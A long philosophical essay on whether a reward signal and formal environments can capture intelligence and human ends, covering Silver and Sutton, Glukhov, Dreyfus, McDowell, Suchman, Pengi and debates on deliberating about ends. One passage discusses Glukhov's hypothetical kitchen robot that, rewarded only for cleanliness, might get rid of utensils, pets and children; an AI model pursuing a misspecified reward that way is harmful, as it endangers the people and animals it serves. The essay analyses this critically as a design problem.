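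Silver and colleagues accept much of this. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they say that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. They also accept that some knowledge has to come before experience, as with a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplied that knowledge over many generations, so the abilities of animals are not evidence that an agent could learn the same things from reward in a single lifetime. Engineers can give an agent knowledge before it learns from reward, and in 2026 they usually do so by training it on human text.

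A review in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on repeated assertion rather than specific evidence. This criticism is unfair to the results from Go, but it is reasonable for the squirrel and pebble collector examples, which describe what would be useful and are not experiments.

### Behaviourism and economic man

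Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the thesis repeats two older theories that failed. The first is behaviourism, which explained what animals and people do by their history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Glukhov matches these to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. Silver and his co-authors had already answered that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build up and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even B. F. Skinner, the most radical behaviourist, did not deny that internal states exist, but gave them little part in explaining behaviour. In Glukhov's view, behaviourism declined because it could not explain how people think, imagine and plan.

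The best reply is that reinforcement learning defines a problem without specifying how the agent solves it. Skinner could leave an animal's internal workings to others, but an engineer has to build the agent's, and may include a model of the world and a procedure for planning with it. Glukhov thinks that intelligence requires foresight and the ability to represent reality, and the framework allows an agent to have both. His comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that reward explains intelligence, because reward cannot explain why two agents with the same reward and environment can end up with very different abilities if they learn in different ways.

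The second theory is that of economic man, who always acts to maximise his wealth. Glukhov points out that the typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they could have earned honestly. A defender can say that the reward need not be money, and that an inventor may care about recognition or enjoy the work. Glukhov anticipates this reply and argues that once the reward includes everything that might move an entrepreneur, nobody can identify what entrepreneurs maximise or how they know they are maximising it.

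He is right that the defence weakens the theory, because no behaviour could count against it if the reward is whatever makes a person's actual behaviour come out best. The squirrel example was interesting because its reward was simple and fixed in advance. The simple rewards that economists have tried for people do not fit, and the rewards that do fit are hard to write down before seeing what the person does. The reward hypothesis could still be true, since it requires only that some suitable reward exists, but it gives little help to anyone who has to find one.

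Glukhov's other main objection concerns Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They suggest that it would have to learn to recognise utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov answers that it could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints and revise them whenever the family has a new pet or child. In the original example, a human inspector occasionally judges how clean the kitchen is, and could give the robot a low score for an empty house. But the inspector would arrive after the harm was done, and a robot should not have to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. The purpose included more than cleanliness, and most of what the designer left out was common knowledge about homes.

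### Rewards from experience

Four years later, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, returned to open-ended tasks in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They acknowledged that the agents that mastered board games and video games "did not leap the gap" from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. Language models trained on human writing could handle a much wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton thought they had lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They proposed combining this breadth with discovery by having agents learn mainly from their own actions and the results, in a single stream of experience that could last for years.

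Many language models learn from people who judge an answer without seeing its effects, as when an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it. Silver and Sutton propose basing the reward on the result instead, as when someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted. They call this a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of what the agent did. An agent trained on an expert's ratings is limited to recipes that the expert can recognise as good, and a grounded reward removes that limit. They think such signals are plentiful, and their many examples include profit, exam results, crop yields, heart rate and energy consumption.

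Silver and Sutton propose that a second learning system choose and combine reward signals to suit what the user asks for, instead of fixing one signal permanently. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent would maximise this combination from day to day, and the second system would adjust it when the user occasionally said how satisfied she was. This answers Glukhov better than the kitchen robot did, because it allows for competing aims and for mistakes in the first choice of reward. However, it works only for mistakes that the user notices and can still correct, and Silver and Sutton say that it cannot guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

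Their evidence came mostly from tasks with exact tests. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Machine mathematics has since gone well beyond olympiad problems. But a proof checker makes mathematics much like a formal game, so success there does not show that the method would work with fitness or education. Sutton made the case again in a talk recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). By late 2026 reinforcement learning had become a standard part of training the leading language models, but it supplemented human text, whereas he and Silver had expected experience to replace it.

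Another of their examples is a user who asks for help with learning Spanish, where the reward might be her exam results. Suppose she passes the exams, then visits her husband's parents and finds she cannot follow a conversation with them. She reports that she is dissatisfied, and the system gives less weight to exams and more to conversation. Her satisfaction now defines the goal, as the exam results were supposed to. She can report it as a number, but before the visit she could not have said what would raise it.

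## The view that skilled action cannot be reduced to rules

The parents-in-law in the Spanish example speak the language fluently but could not write down how. They can tell a joke from an insult, and a pause for thought from an offended silence, but would struggle to give rules for either. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticising artificial intelligence while teaching at MIT in the 1960s, thought most everyday skill is like this. He held that people see what a situation calls for without working through rules, and that rule-based programs succeed only where someone has already decided what is relevant.

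### Noticing the rook

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Eight years later, chess programs were still poor, and the one Simon wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice.

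Dreyfus examined a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works out what would follow if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus called the working out "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and thought that no program did anything like it. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, which is too few to find the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus questioned whether a much faster, unconscious search could explain the noticing. He asked why such a search would stop before finding the best move, and why the player would switch to a slow, conscious version of the same process.

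He concluded that zeroing in is not a search. The rest of the board stays at the edge of the player's attention and makes one area look promising or dangerous. In the same way, the front of a house looks thicker than a facade to someone who knows the rooms behind it.

### What might matter in a horse race

A computer could in principle search the whole of chess, so this objection was only a practical one there. Dreyfus thought activities without fixed rules raise a deeper objection. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally a fact like this decides the race. A machine that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish. If it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. Sampling the neglected facts at random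 would not help, because the machine would need a complete list of them and nobody can write one.

This is Bar-Hillel's doubt about relevance, which logicians met again in the frame problem and the qualification problem. Dreyfus added that people do not need the list, because such facts stay in the background until something brings them forward. He also granted that a machine using only age, jockey and past results might do better than the average handicapper. That concession weakens the argument considerably, because people overlook the goldenrod too, and a simple model can beat them over a season even if it always misses it.

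Dreyfus argued that a program added to pick out the relevant facts would itself need a way to tell essential facts from inessential ones, and so would any program that supplied it. The regress would end only when a programmer drew the distinction. He saw a similar problem with definitions. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes "danger" only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not leave a term vague in this way, so its definitions would be either crude or circular.

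Dreyfus used these arguments to divide intelligent activity into four areas. Computers had no difficulty with the first two, rote association (such as learning nonsense syllables) and simple formal tasks (such as noughts and crosses). He expected only limited progress on the third, complex formal systems such as chess and Go, because they are too large to search exhaustively. The fourth was "non-formal" behaviour, such as solving riddles, using ordinary language, translating and recognising distorted patterns. People learn these from examples, and he judged them completely out of reach of digital computers.

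Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could work because Dreyfus could not imagine how one would. The charge fits the chess argument, since Dreyfus showed that players probably do not find the rook by checking pieces one at a time, but a computer might find it in some other way.

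### A world made of blocks

Dreyfus gave the full version of his critique in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attributed four assumptions to AI researchers and held that their project needed at least one of them. The biological assumption is that the brain works by something like on/off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on pieces of information according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be formalised, whether or not people store it that way. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a separate symbol could represent.

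Only the last two assumptions matter for formalising an activity. A description of business could be complete even if no business person thought in its terms, so evidence about brains or introspection does not refute it. Dreyfus had to show that no complete description exists, and his main argument was that a fact's significance depends on the situation.

The best apparent counterexample was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It took typed English commands and answered questions about blocks, pyramids and other simple objects on a screen. Dreyfus (1998) recalled in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* that researchers called such a domain a micro-world and hoped to reach human intelligence by building ever larger ones.

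Dreyfus thought SHRDLU worked because Winograd had left out everything except blocks. A person could tell it which blocks he owned, and it would then answer questions about ownership correctly. But in the Dutch dispute over the tent, ownership depended on whether van der Velde had sold the tent or lent it, and on what gratitude and unpaid work implied about that. A world of blocks has no sales, loans, gratitude or unpaid work, and adding more blocks would not supply them.

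In *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), Dreyfus argued that the everyday world cannot be assembled by joining micro-worlds, such as one for selling and another for gratitude, because smaller worlds presuppose the everyday one. The worlds of business and the theatre, for example, are special ways of living in an everyday world that everyone involved already shares. An actor who signs a contract relies on the same understanding of promises, money and embarrassment as anyone else.

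The argument is persuasive about hand-written micro-worlds, and SHRDLU's successors did not grow into general systems. It is weaker as a claim about every possible method, because a learner might start from a broad record of the everyday world instead of from its parts.

### Doing the same thing without a formula

The philosopher John McDowell reached a similar conclusion about rules without discussing computers. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) asks what a kind person knows. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it, so McDowell describes kindness as a sensitivity, something like a perceptual capacity. It must be more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because a kind person sometimes has to respect someone's right even though doing so will upset a friend. Recognising such cases takes a sense of fairness, and McDowell infers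 that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others.

McDowell denies that this knowledge consists of principles, which the person combines with the facts of the case to deduce what to do. He writes that however carefully someone drew up the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong. The author need not have changed his mind for this to happen, because his view of the matter never fitted a formula.

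McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that acting consistently means following a principle one could state. He attacks the assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with his continuing this way, and so was his saying "I'm adding 2 each time". We never have more than a finite stretch of correct answers as evidence that other pupils have a mental mechanism, the grasped rule, that keeps them on track. McDowell accepts our confidence in the next pupil, but argues that such confidence rests on shared training and a shared sense of what is similar to what, even in arithmetic, where there is a formula. If arithmetic depends on these, a judgement about kindness is no less rational for obviously depending on them.

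He supports this by pointing to how people teach such judgements. A child learns what kindness requires through a few examples and some discussion of them, and can then handle new cases. This would be even harder to explain if the child had to extract a hidden universal formula from those few examples.

When two concerns conflict, acting well depends on what a person notices. In one of McDowell's cases, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Both the party and the trouble are facts about the evening, and the good friend sees the trouble as the one that matters. No ranking made in advance could pick out the right concern on every evening. McDowell adds that a virtuous person does not weigh the attractive alternative at all. When courage calls for standing firm, the situation has "silenced" the danger, so it is no reason to run away. A reward that subtracts points for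 danger and adds more for courage favours the right act, but it models a person who overcomes temptation, whom Aristotle ranked below the virtuous person.

McDowell's argument about adding 2 shows that someone can judge consistently without a formula. His conclusion also requires that moral outlooks have no formula, and the argument cannot establish this, because adding 2 does have one. For that he relies on his claim that it is obvious "to an unprejudiced eye" and on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. A defender of rules can also propose weaker ones, such as "that a friend is in trouble always counts in favour of helping". McDowell's hard cases do not refute such rules, because they state what counts but not how much. For the same reason, they do not tell anyone whether to leave the party.

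### Rules and computation

Even if no rules of conduct capture what a kind person sees, a machine might still compute it. McDowell's argument concerns principles that a person could state and apply as reasons. He allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people act as they do, and his paper does not imply that a computer could not reproduce that mechanism's output.

In 1965, Dreyfus granted that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. But he argued that such a simulation would work on equations for chemical and physical processes, not on rooks and pawns, so it would not show that a chess player follows rules about chess. He compared the brain to a solution of ions settling into equilibrium. A computer can solve the equations for this process step by step, perhaps over centuries, but the ions do not go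 through those steps. He dismissed simulating the brain as impractical because nobody knew its equations, and solving them would take too long.

The distinction also matters for measuring success. If no list of principles defines good friendship, nobody can write a reward for it as a list of conditions. A person could still judge each case, or a program could learn to do so from such judgements, but there is no guarantee that the program would judge new cases as a good friend would.

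### The photocopier's plan

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happens when people do not follow a machine's plan for them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she described video recordings of people using a large photocopier for the first time with a computerised help system. They worked in pairs so that they would discuss what they were doing. Users told the system what they wanted to copy, and it selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions one at a time. It could track their progress only by detecting a few actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover.

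Suchman set out each session in parallel columns. One column listed the users' actions that the machine could not detect, and another listed those it could. The others showed what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it. Most of what the users did was in the first column. They read instructions to each other, pointed at the wrong part, disagreed and changed their minds. If they misunderstood an instruction but still triggered the expected event, the machine went on to the next step, and the mistake became apparent much later. Sometimes they thought something had gone wrong when nothing had. Repeated instructions were especially confusing, because they could mean either to do the step again for the next page or that the users had done it wrongly. A human helper watching them would have seen that they were having difficulty.

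The plan did not account for what the users thought they were doing, and the machine could not detect it. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. Someone canoeing through rapids may plan a route and later refer to it to explain what happened, but in the water they rely on skill and respond to the current.

The study is good evidence about one photocopier with few sensors. A better-equipped machine could have detected more of what the users did. Extending the findings to human action in general requires further argument.

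### Whether situated action is symbolic

In the best-known reply, *Situated Action*, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (1993) objected that experienced canoeists do plan, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the route would be foolish to attempt it. A good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off course. They took a plan to be a strategy that uses current information to choose each action, not a fixed sequence of steps. Such a strategy is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Suchman's criticism is effective against fixed sequences but not against policies.

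They also argued that skilled action is symbolic even when it feels immediate. By a symbol they meant a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, whether or not anyone is aware of it. A driver's skill might include the rule

if the road curves to the left, turn to the left

where perception produces the symbol for the curve and the symbol for turning starts the muscles moving. Experienced drivers are unaware of these steps, but awareness is a separate matter. What if the road forks, with one branch curving left and the other going straight on? Vera and Simon answered that the rule does not need to list such exceptions, because other rules direct attention and so settle which branch counts as "the road".

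William Clancey (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Situated Action*, he called their view a category error because it assumes that brain processes are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read.

Vera and Simon define a symbol so broadly that it is hard to think of a skilled system the definition would exclude. They won the argument over whether situated action can be described symbolically, but such a broad definition says less about how that action works. In their example, the rule about turning is trivial. The hard part is getting from the light on the retina to "the road curves to the left", which they acknowledged AI had managed only with great difficulty. Dreyfus had also located the skill in perception when he wrote about noticing the rook.

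### A penguin without a plan

In *Pengi* (1987), Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program they had built at MIT to play the video game Pengo without following a plan. According to Spector's *Situated Activity*, the player moves a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide.

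A year later, Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, explained how Pengi handles a situation that calls for looking ahead. The penguin wants to hit a bee, but no block is in line with it. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, the block will stop against another, and a second kick will then send it at the bee. A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go to the top, and kick it again. While carrying out these steps, it would have to keep checking a long list of conditions, because the bee might move at any time. Pengi has no stored list of steps. It looks at the board again at each moment and decides what to do, taking into account what might happen next.

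Pengi's central system is a circuit whose output depends only on its present input. Much of the processing happens in the visual system, which picks out things by their role in what the penguin is doing. Pengi registers "the bee I am chasing", which may be a different bee a few seconds later, whereas a traditional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and track its location. Pengi also doesn't need a model of the whole maze.

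Agre and Chapman took this to show that behaviour can look planned when no plan produces it. They thought that people do make plans, but use them like spoken directions, working out at each point how the words apply to the situation. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* made the stronger claim that plans are not necessary for activity, and not necessarily useful. It was a reply to Matthew Ginsberg, who had criticised systems that fix a response to every situation in advance, arguing that the number of situations grows too fast.

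Pengi is a working counterexample to the idea that sensible action requires a plan. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can formalise human activity, because Pengo is a video game with exact rules and few controls. Agre and Chapman also chose the roles that Pengi could recognise, so they, like SHRDLU's designer, had already decided what was relevant. A program that selects an action from what it currently perceives is also an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. Pengi therefore counts against the logicians' picture of action as deduction followed by execution, but it is compatible with the view that an agent needs only observations, actions and a reward.

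### What trained networks change

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did not think that written rules were the only way to build an intelligent machine. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, later contrasted two traditions in AI, one that manipulated symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and another that simulated networks of neurons and took learning as its model. The leading systems of 2026 belong to the second tradition. A language model can recognise a joke because training on examples adjusted billions of numbers in it, without anyone writing down the rules.

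This supports much of what Dreyfus said about method. Researchers did not achieve fluent translation or reliable handwriting recognition by listing rules. In chess and Go, AlphaZero combined a trained network, which judges positions and suggests promising moves, with a search that looks ahead. This resembles his distinction between zeroing in and counting out.

But in these programs a digital computer does both the zeroing in and the counting out, and Dreyfus had thought it capable only of the latter. He also wrote that machines able to perform non-formal activities "could not be digital computers". Ordinary digital hardware now translates, answers riddles and recognises distorted patterns, often very well. He wrongly assumed that because a computer's basic operations are exact, the information it handles must be unambiguous too. A network can represent a word as partly one thing and partly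 another and resolve the ambiguity from context, all with exact arithmetic. He had allowed for simulating a brain and for writing rules about the task, but training a network on the task is different from both.

McDowell's position holds up better because he made no prediction about machines. A language model can extend a few examples to new cases without anyone stating a principle, as he said pupils do. Whether it does this in the same way as people depends on how it behaves in cases that its training did not cover and its testers did not anticipate.

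A defender of Dreyfus today can argue that language models take what is relevant from human writing rather than discovering it themselves. People with bodies, needs and a shared way of life wrote the text, and it already reflects what mattered to them. On this account, training data supplies a model with what is relevant, as Winograd did for SHRDLU, but on an enormously larger scale. The model should then fail where relevance depends on something nobody wrote down, such as the fact that two colleagues in an office are no longer on speaking terms.

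Children also get most of their sense of relevance from other people, so inheriting it is not enough to disqualify a machine. The prediction about unrecorded facts is the better part of the defence, but it is weaker than Dreyfus's 1965 claim, because a model that can ask questions, or that has worked in the office for a month, may find out about the quarrel. A defender could answer that the model will not notice the quarrel as a colleague would, because it has nothing at stake. To test this, the defender would have to name a task at which such a model will fail, and the tasks Dreyfus named in 1965 are now poor candidates.

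## The view that people work out their ends while acting

An agent in a formal environment has a measure of success before it takes its first action. The student of Spanish also started with one, passing exams, but a visit to her husband's parents showed her that she wanted something else from the language. Several philosophers think her case is normal and that people often work out what they want while pursuing it. If they are right, someone could describe the actions and situations in an activity perfectly and still be unable to write down its measure of success, because the person doing the activity does not yet know what that measure is.

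### What would count as a good holiday

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what leads to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, disagreed in a 1962 paper, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out the means is theoretical reasoning, because it involves finding out what causes what. Whether a taxi will reach the airport in time is a question about traffic, and someone with no wish to travel could answer it. The fares and the chances in the airport example were facts of this kind, but the traveller still had to decide how much the trip mattered.

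Calling only this last step practical seems too restrictive, because ordering the steps of a long plan is also part of deciding what to do. But the last step is the one the calculation could not supply.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, accepted Aristotle's remark but denied that it limits deliberation to means. He pointed out that something can be "toward the end" in two ways. It can be a means to the end, as a drug is a means of relieving pain, or it can be what Wiggins called a constituent of the end, something that in itself counts as achieving the end, wholly or partly.

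Suppose a couple want a good holiday. Booking the flight is a means to it. A week of walking in the hills is a constituent of it, because the walking is part of the holiday itself. When they choose between the hills and a city, they are working out what a good holiday would be for them this year. They could know everything about prices, trains and the weather and still not have the answer. People face the same problem in working out what a good life would be. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem, one that a person can get wrong.

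A program cannot compute "the quality of the holiday" from a record of what happened. It can compute a score from a formula that assigns points to sunshine, walking, museums and rest, but whoever writes the formula has already deliberated about what makes a holiday good.

Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown, argues in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* that one way of specifying an end can fit better than another with a person's other commitments. On this view, the choice between the hills and the city need not be arbitrary, even if no fact about causes decides it. Richardson argues that people can deliberate in this way even about their ultimate ends. He also considers the doubt that anybody does, since an ultimate end may be a philosopher's invention that plays no part in ordinary deliberation. That doubt has little force for holidays, which couples discuss every year, but more for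 the good life as a whole, which many people may never discuss in those terms.

### Learning what matters

The couple start with a vague end and make it precise. Elijah Millgram, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks people also learn new ends from experience. In *Practical Induction* (1997) he compares this to ordinary induction, which generalises from particular observations. Andrei Buckareff, reviewing the book, gives the example of someone who has drunk many pints of Guinness, found each worth drinking, and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Both the premises and the conclusion are judgements about what is worth doing. Millgram thinks people need this kind of inference because their circumstances keep changing, and what they already want often gives them no guidance in unfamiliar ones. He thinks they also rely on it to work out how their various concerns fit together,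 and that without that they could not act as one person with a coherent set of plans.

An opponent can explain the Guinness case without any new form of inference. The drinker predicts from past experience that he will enjoy the next pint. He already wants a beer he will enjoy, so he orders one. The prediction is ordinary theoretical reasoning, and the rest is a choice of means. Buckareff bases this objection on a rule the philosopher Gilbert Harman once proposed, that reasoning should not count as practical if theoretical reasoning alone can reach the conclusion.

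Millgram replies that the explanation works only if the person already has a desire that matches the prediction. He argues that people may have no such desire in an area of life that is new to them. A new parent, for instance, might discover that the quiet hour after the baby's evening feed is worth protecting, without having wanted anything like it before. The opponent can answer that she always wanted to enjoy her life, a desire general enough to match anything. Buckareff is not certain that Millgram has met the objection.

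Reinforcement learning makes the opponent's answer precise. An agent can start with no information about which situations are good and learn from experience how much reward tends to follow each one, while what counts as reward stays the same. If enjoyment is a person's reward, then people learn in the same way that Guinness or a quiet hour is worthwhile.

A later paper by Millgram suggests a reply. According to C. Thi Nguyen's summary in *Games Unlike Life* (2023), interest is a sign that a desire is good to have, and boredom is a sign that the person should replace it. Someone who only wanted to avoid boredom would have every reason to take a pill that made a pointless job fascinating, but someone who used boredom as evidence would not, because the pill would make that evidence worthless. The two would usually make the same choices, however, so it is hard to tell from behaviour which of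 them a real person resembles.

Nguyen describes trying out many ends, including becoming a technology entrepreneur, a neurobiologist and a food reviewer. Each changed how he spent his days. When he took up Korean cooking, he could not buy some of the ingredients in Utah, so he began growing herbs and vegetables, and was soon weeding every weekend and reading about compost. On this account, a person evaluates the whole way of living that an end brings, and can rarely foresee much of it when adopting the end.

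Agnes Callard, a philosopher at Chicago, discusses a harder case in *Aspiration* (2018). A student enrols in a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She cannot yet hear in it what music lovers hear, so she does not have their reason for listening. She might also want a good grade, but that would not explain why she keeps trying to listen well when nobody is marking her. Callard holds that such a person acts on a value she only partly grasps and expects to grasp better as she goes on.

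When the student starts the course, she does not know what loving classical music would be like. An opponent can say that loving it is an ordinary end, and that she will have succeeded when she does, but she is in a poor position to apply this test at the start. If she wrote a reward function on the first day, it would express a beginner's idea of musical pleasure. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that transformative experiences can change people's preferences and goals unpredictably, and that this is a difficulty for standard models of rational choice.

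### The case for starting from a given end

Instrumentalism is the view that all reasons for action are reasons for taking means to an end. According to Millgram's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, it is the default view in contemporary philosophy even though critics have refuted it many times. It suits anyone building a formal environment, because they can take the end as given and concentrate on how to reach it.

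Its best defender is Candace Vogler, in *Reasonably Vicious* (2002). She thinks the refutations succeed only against versions based on a theory of how desires and beliefs work in the mind, and she bases her own on the structure of actions. Someone making a persimmon and hazelnut salad chops the nuts, slices the persimmons, adds watercress and tosses it all with the dressing. If asked why she is chopping nuts, she can answer that she is making a salad. Each step is rational because it helps complete the action, and it would be irrational to keep chopping nuts once the salad is made. Vogler calls a reason calculative whether the step is a means to making the salad, like buying the watercress, or part of making it, like chopping the nuts.

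She accepts that people have other reasons, such as pleasure, but argues that these depend on calculative ones. Anyone who has another kind of reason for doing something must nearly always have a calculative reason too. But a person can have a calculative reason alone, as when she ties her shoes without any idea of the good life behind it. People can therefore dismiss criticism of their pleasures, but not of the steps they take toward their ends. Vogler draws the disturbing conclusion that a person can be thoroughly wicked without being irrational, since no end is compulsory. Her book takes its title from this conclusion.

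Vogler's view can accommodate much of what Wiggins said. Once the couple have decided on a walking holiday, each walk is part of it, so they have a calculative reason to set out. But they first have to decide what the parts of their holiday will be, whereas a recipe already specifies the parts of a salad and when it is finished. Vogler could reply that rationality does not require any particular decision. That may be true, but the couple still have to decide, and whoever writes the reward function has to know what they decided.

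Vogler's view also requires less than a formal environment does. It requires that each action has an end, while an environment requires one measure of success that stays the same for the whole period it describes. Suppose someone studies law for two years, finds that she cares more about looking after people, and trains as a nurse. Vogler's account fits her whole career, because every day she acts for an end and takes steps towards it. But those daily ends don't supply a single measure of success for the whole career. The change would be a failure by a lawyer's measure, and the first two years would be a waste of time by a nurse's.

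### What games leave out

Games are the clearest examples of activities with a given end, and Millgram and Nguyen disagreed in 2023 about what people can learn from them. Nguyen had built on Suits's idea that players accept unnecessary obstacles for the activity of overcoming them. He distinguished striving play, in which a person takes on a game's goal for the sake of the struggle, from achievement play, in which the person plays because the win matters. A striving player adopts the goal for an evening, pursues it wholeheartedly and then drops it. He also argued that each game makes its players act in a particular way by giving them a goal, abilities and obstacles, so the world's games form a library in which people can try out different ways of acting.

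Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, accepts most of this but thinks the library is biased, because people keep only the games that are good to play. The library therefore contains few ways of acting that would make a poor game.

Playing a game does not involve questioning its objective. A chess player cannot propose that it would be enough to weaken the king's armies, or to make him politically powerless through bad publicity. A player who arranges her pawns in a pretty pattern for its own sake has stopped playing chess. Millgram thinks that outside games, working out what matters is a large part of acting, and that it is often frustrating because people cannot easily tell whether they have got it right. This also makes it hard to score, which helps explain why games leave it out. He allows that *Minecraft* may be an exception, since players in its creative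 mode build whatever they like, but he compares this to playing with Lego, which is a toy and not a game.

Players cannot renegotiate the rules of a game during play. Someone who asks to move a pawn like a knight, even once, has stopped playing chess. Outside games, people change the rules of an activity while they are doing it. Millgram's example is his own profession, analytic philosophy. Its founders rejected arguments from coherence, and their successors brought them back under other names. Novelists also break the rules of their genre, and some citizens disobey the law on principle.

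The difference that matters most for formalisation concerns defeaters, such as the news that the phone system is out of order. Millgram wrote the paper on a trip, while in a quarantine that the Israeli government had imposed to slow the coronavirus. He had good reasons to travel, but he would not have gone if he had known that he would spend the time in isolation. He would also have had reason to stay at home if a pet had had an emergency, or if he had learned that the conference was disreputable or that a certain make of aircraft tended to crash. Nobody could complete this list, and the difficulty lies in noticing that a fact from an unrelated area, such as epidemiology, is relevant to buying a plane ticket.

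In a game, the objective and the rules determine what can count as a defeater. A chess player has a reason not to move a rook if the move would expose her queen, but objections to castles as relics of feudalism have no bearing on the choice. Reasons that come from the game can still be unexpected. In a sheepdog trial on a hot day, a collie may sense that the sheep will bolt if she drives them at the next obstacle as ordered, and take them straight to the final ring instead. Her reason for disobeying still comes from the aim of the trial.

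Outside games, a defeater can change the aim itself. Suppose a consultant is about to accept a contract abroad and realises that she would miss most of her father's last year. This defeats her argument for taking the contract. She may also see that being with her family matters in a way she had overlooked, and rethink what her career is for. In Millgram's terms, she would then have gained a new final end by noticing a defeater, rather than by asking what would serve her existing goals. An environment could include her father's illness as a possible event, with a penalty for being away. But the designer would have to set the penalty beforehand, and the consultant would have set it too low before this happened.

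Millgram's last difference concerns invention. Nguyen's striving player adopts a throwaway end to enter a game, but players hardly ever have to do this again once they are inside. If the hero of a video game must beat Death at chess, the player needs to win that match to continue, so it is achievement play. Players would find it annoying to be told to take a break and enjoy a different game. Games also have trouble rewarding novelty, because whoever writes the scoring rules has only the concepts available at the time. Chess players have invented many openings, but the rules score checkmates, and the people who invented chess had no such score to aim at.

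### Choosing which game to play

Nguyen answers that Millgram is right about a single game but wrong about the practice of playing many. He distinguishes a game's local goal from the player's larger purpose. Everyone who attempts a certain route at a climbing gym has the same local goal of reaching the top, but one climber wants to improve her footwork, another enjoys moving gracefully, another is showing off and another is keeping a scorecard. These purposes can change. A climber who came to train may discover, after a lot of fumbling, that she can be graceful and loves the feeling.

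Players alternate between the two levels, pursuing the local goal for an hour and then stepping back to ask whether it was worth it. Until he played the board game *Galaxy Trucker*, Nguyen did not know there could be "a glorious comedy" in hastily building a machine and watching it fall apart. Once he knew, he could decide whether he wanted more of it, and he thinks this is deliberation about ends.

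Players can also reflect on local goals as a designer would. In *Tigris & Euphrates*, a board game by Reiner Knizia, players collect goods in several categories, but only their smallest category counts towards their score. With four categories, a player holding 9, 9, 9 and 1 loses to a player holding 5 of each, despite having 28 goods to the other's 20. Players therefore worry about their own weakest categories and attack those of others. By comparing such games with similar ones that score the total, they learn how a small change in a goal alters the whole activity. Nguyen calls the practice of playing many games and reflecting on them "practical induction crystallized", a faster and simpler version of what Millgram says people do with their lives.

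Millgram had already granted much of this. He agrees that friends who discuss why last night's game was disappointing, and what to play instead, are probably deliberating about ends, and that people who know many games learn to treat rules as exchangeable. He also grants that a new game can imitate some of the surprises of life. But he doubts that many people use the library in this way. Most visitors to a real library take the quickest route to the book they want, and he expects that most players are affected mainly by the games they play, not by choosing between them. He even suggests that people may take on their life goals through the same capacity that lets them take on the goals of games, and then forget that they did so.

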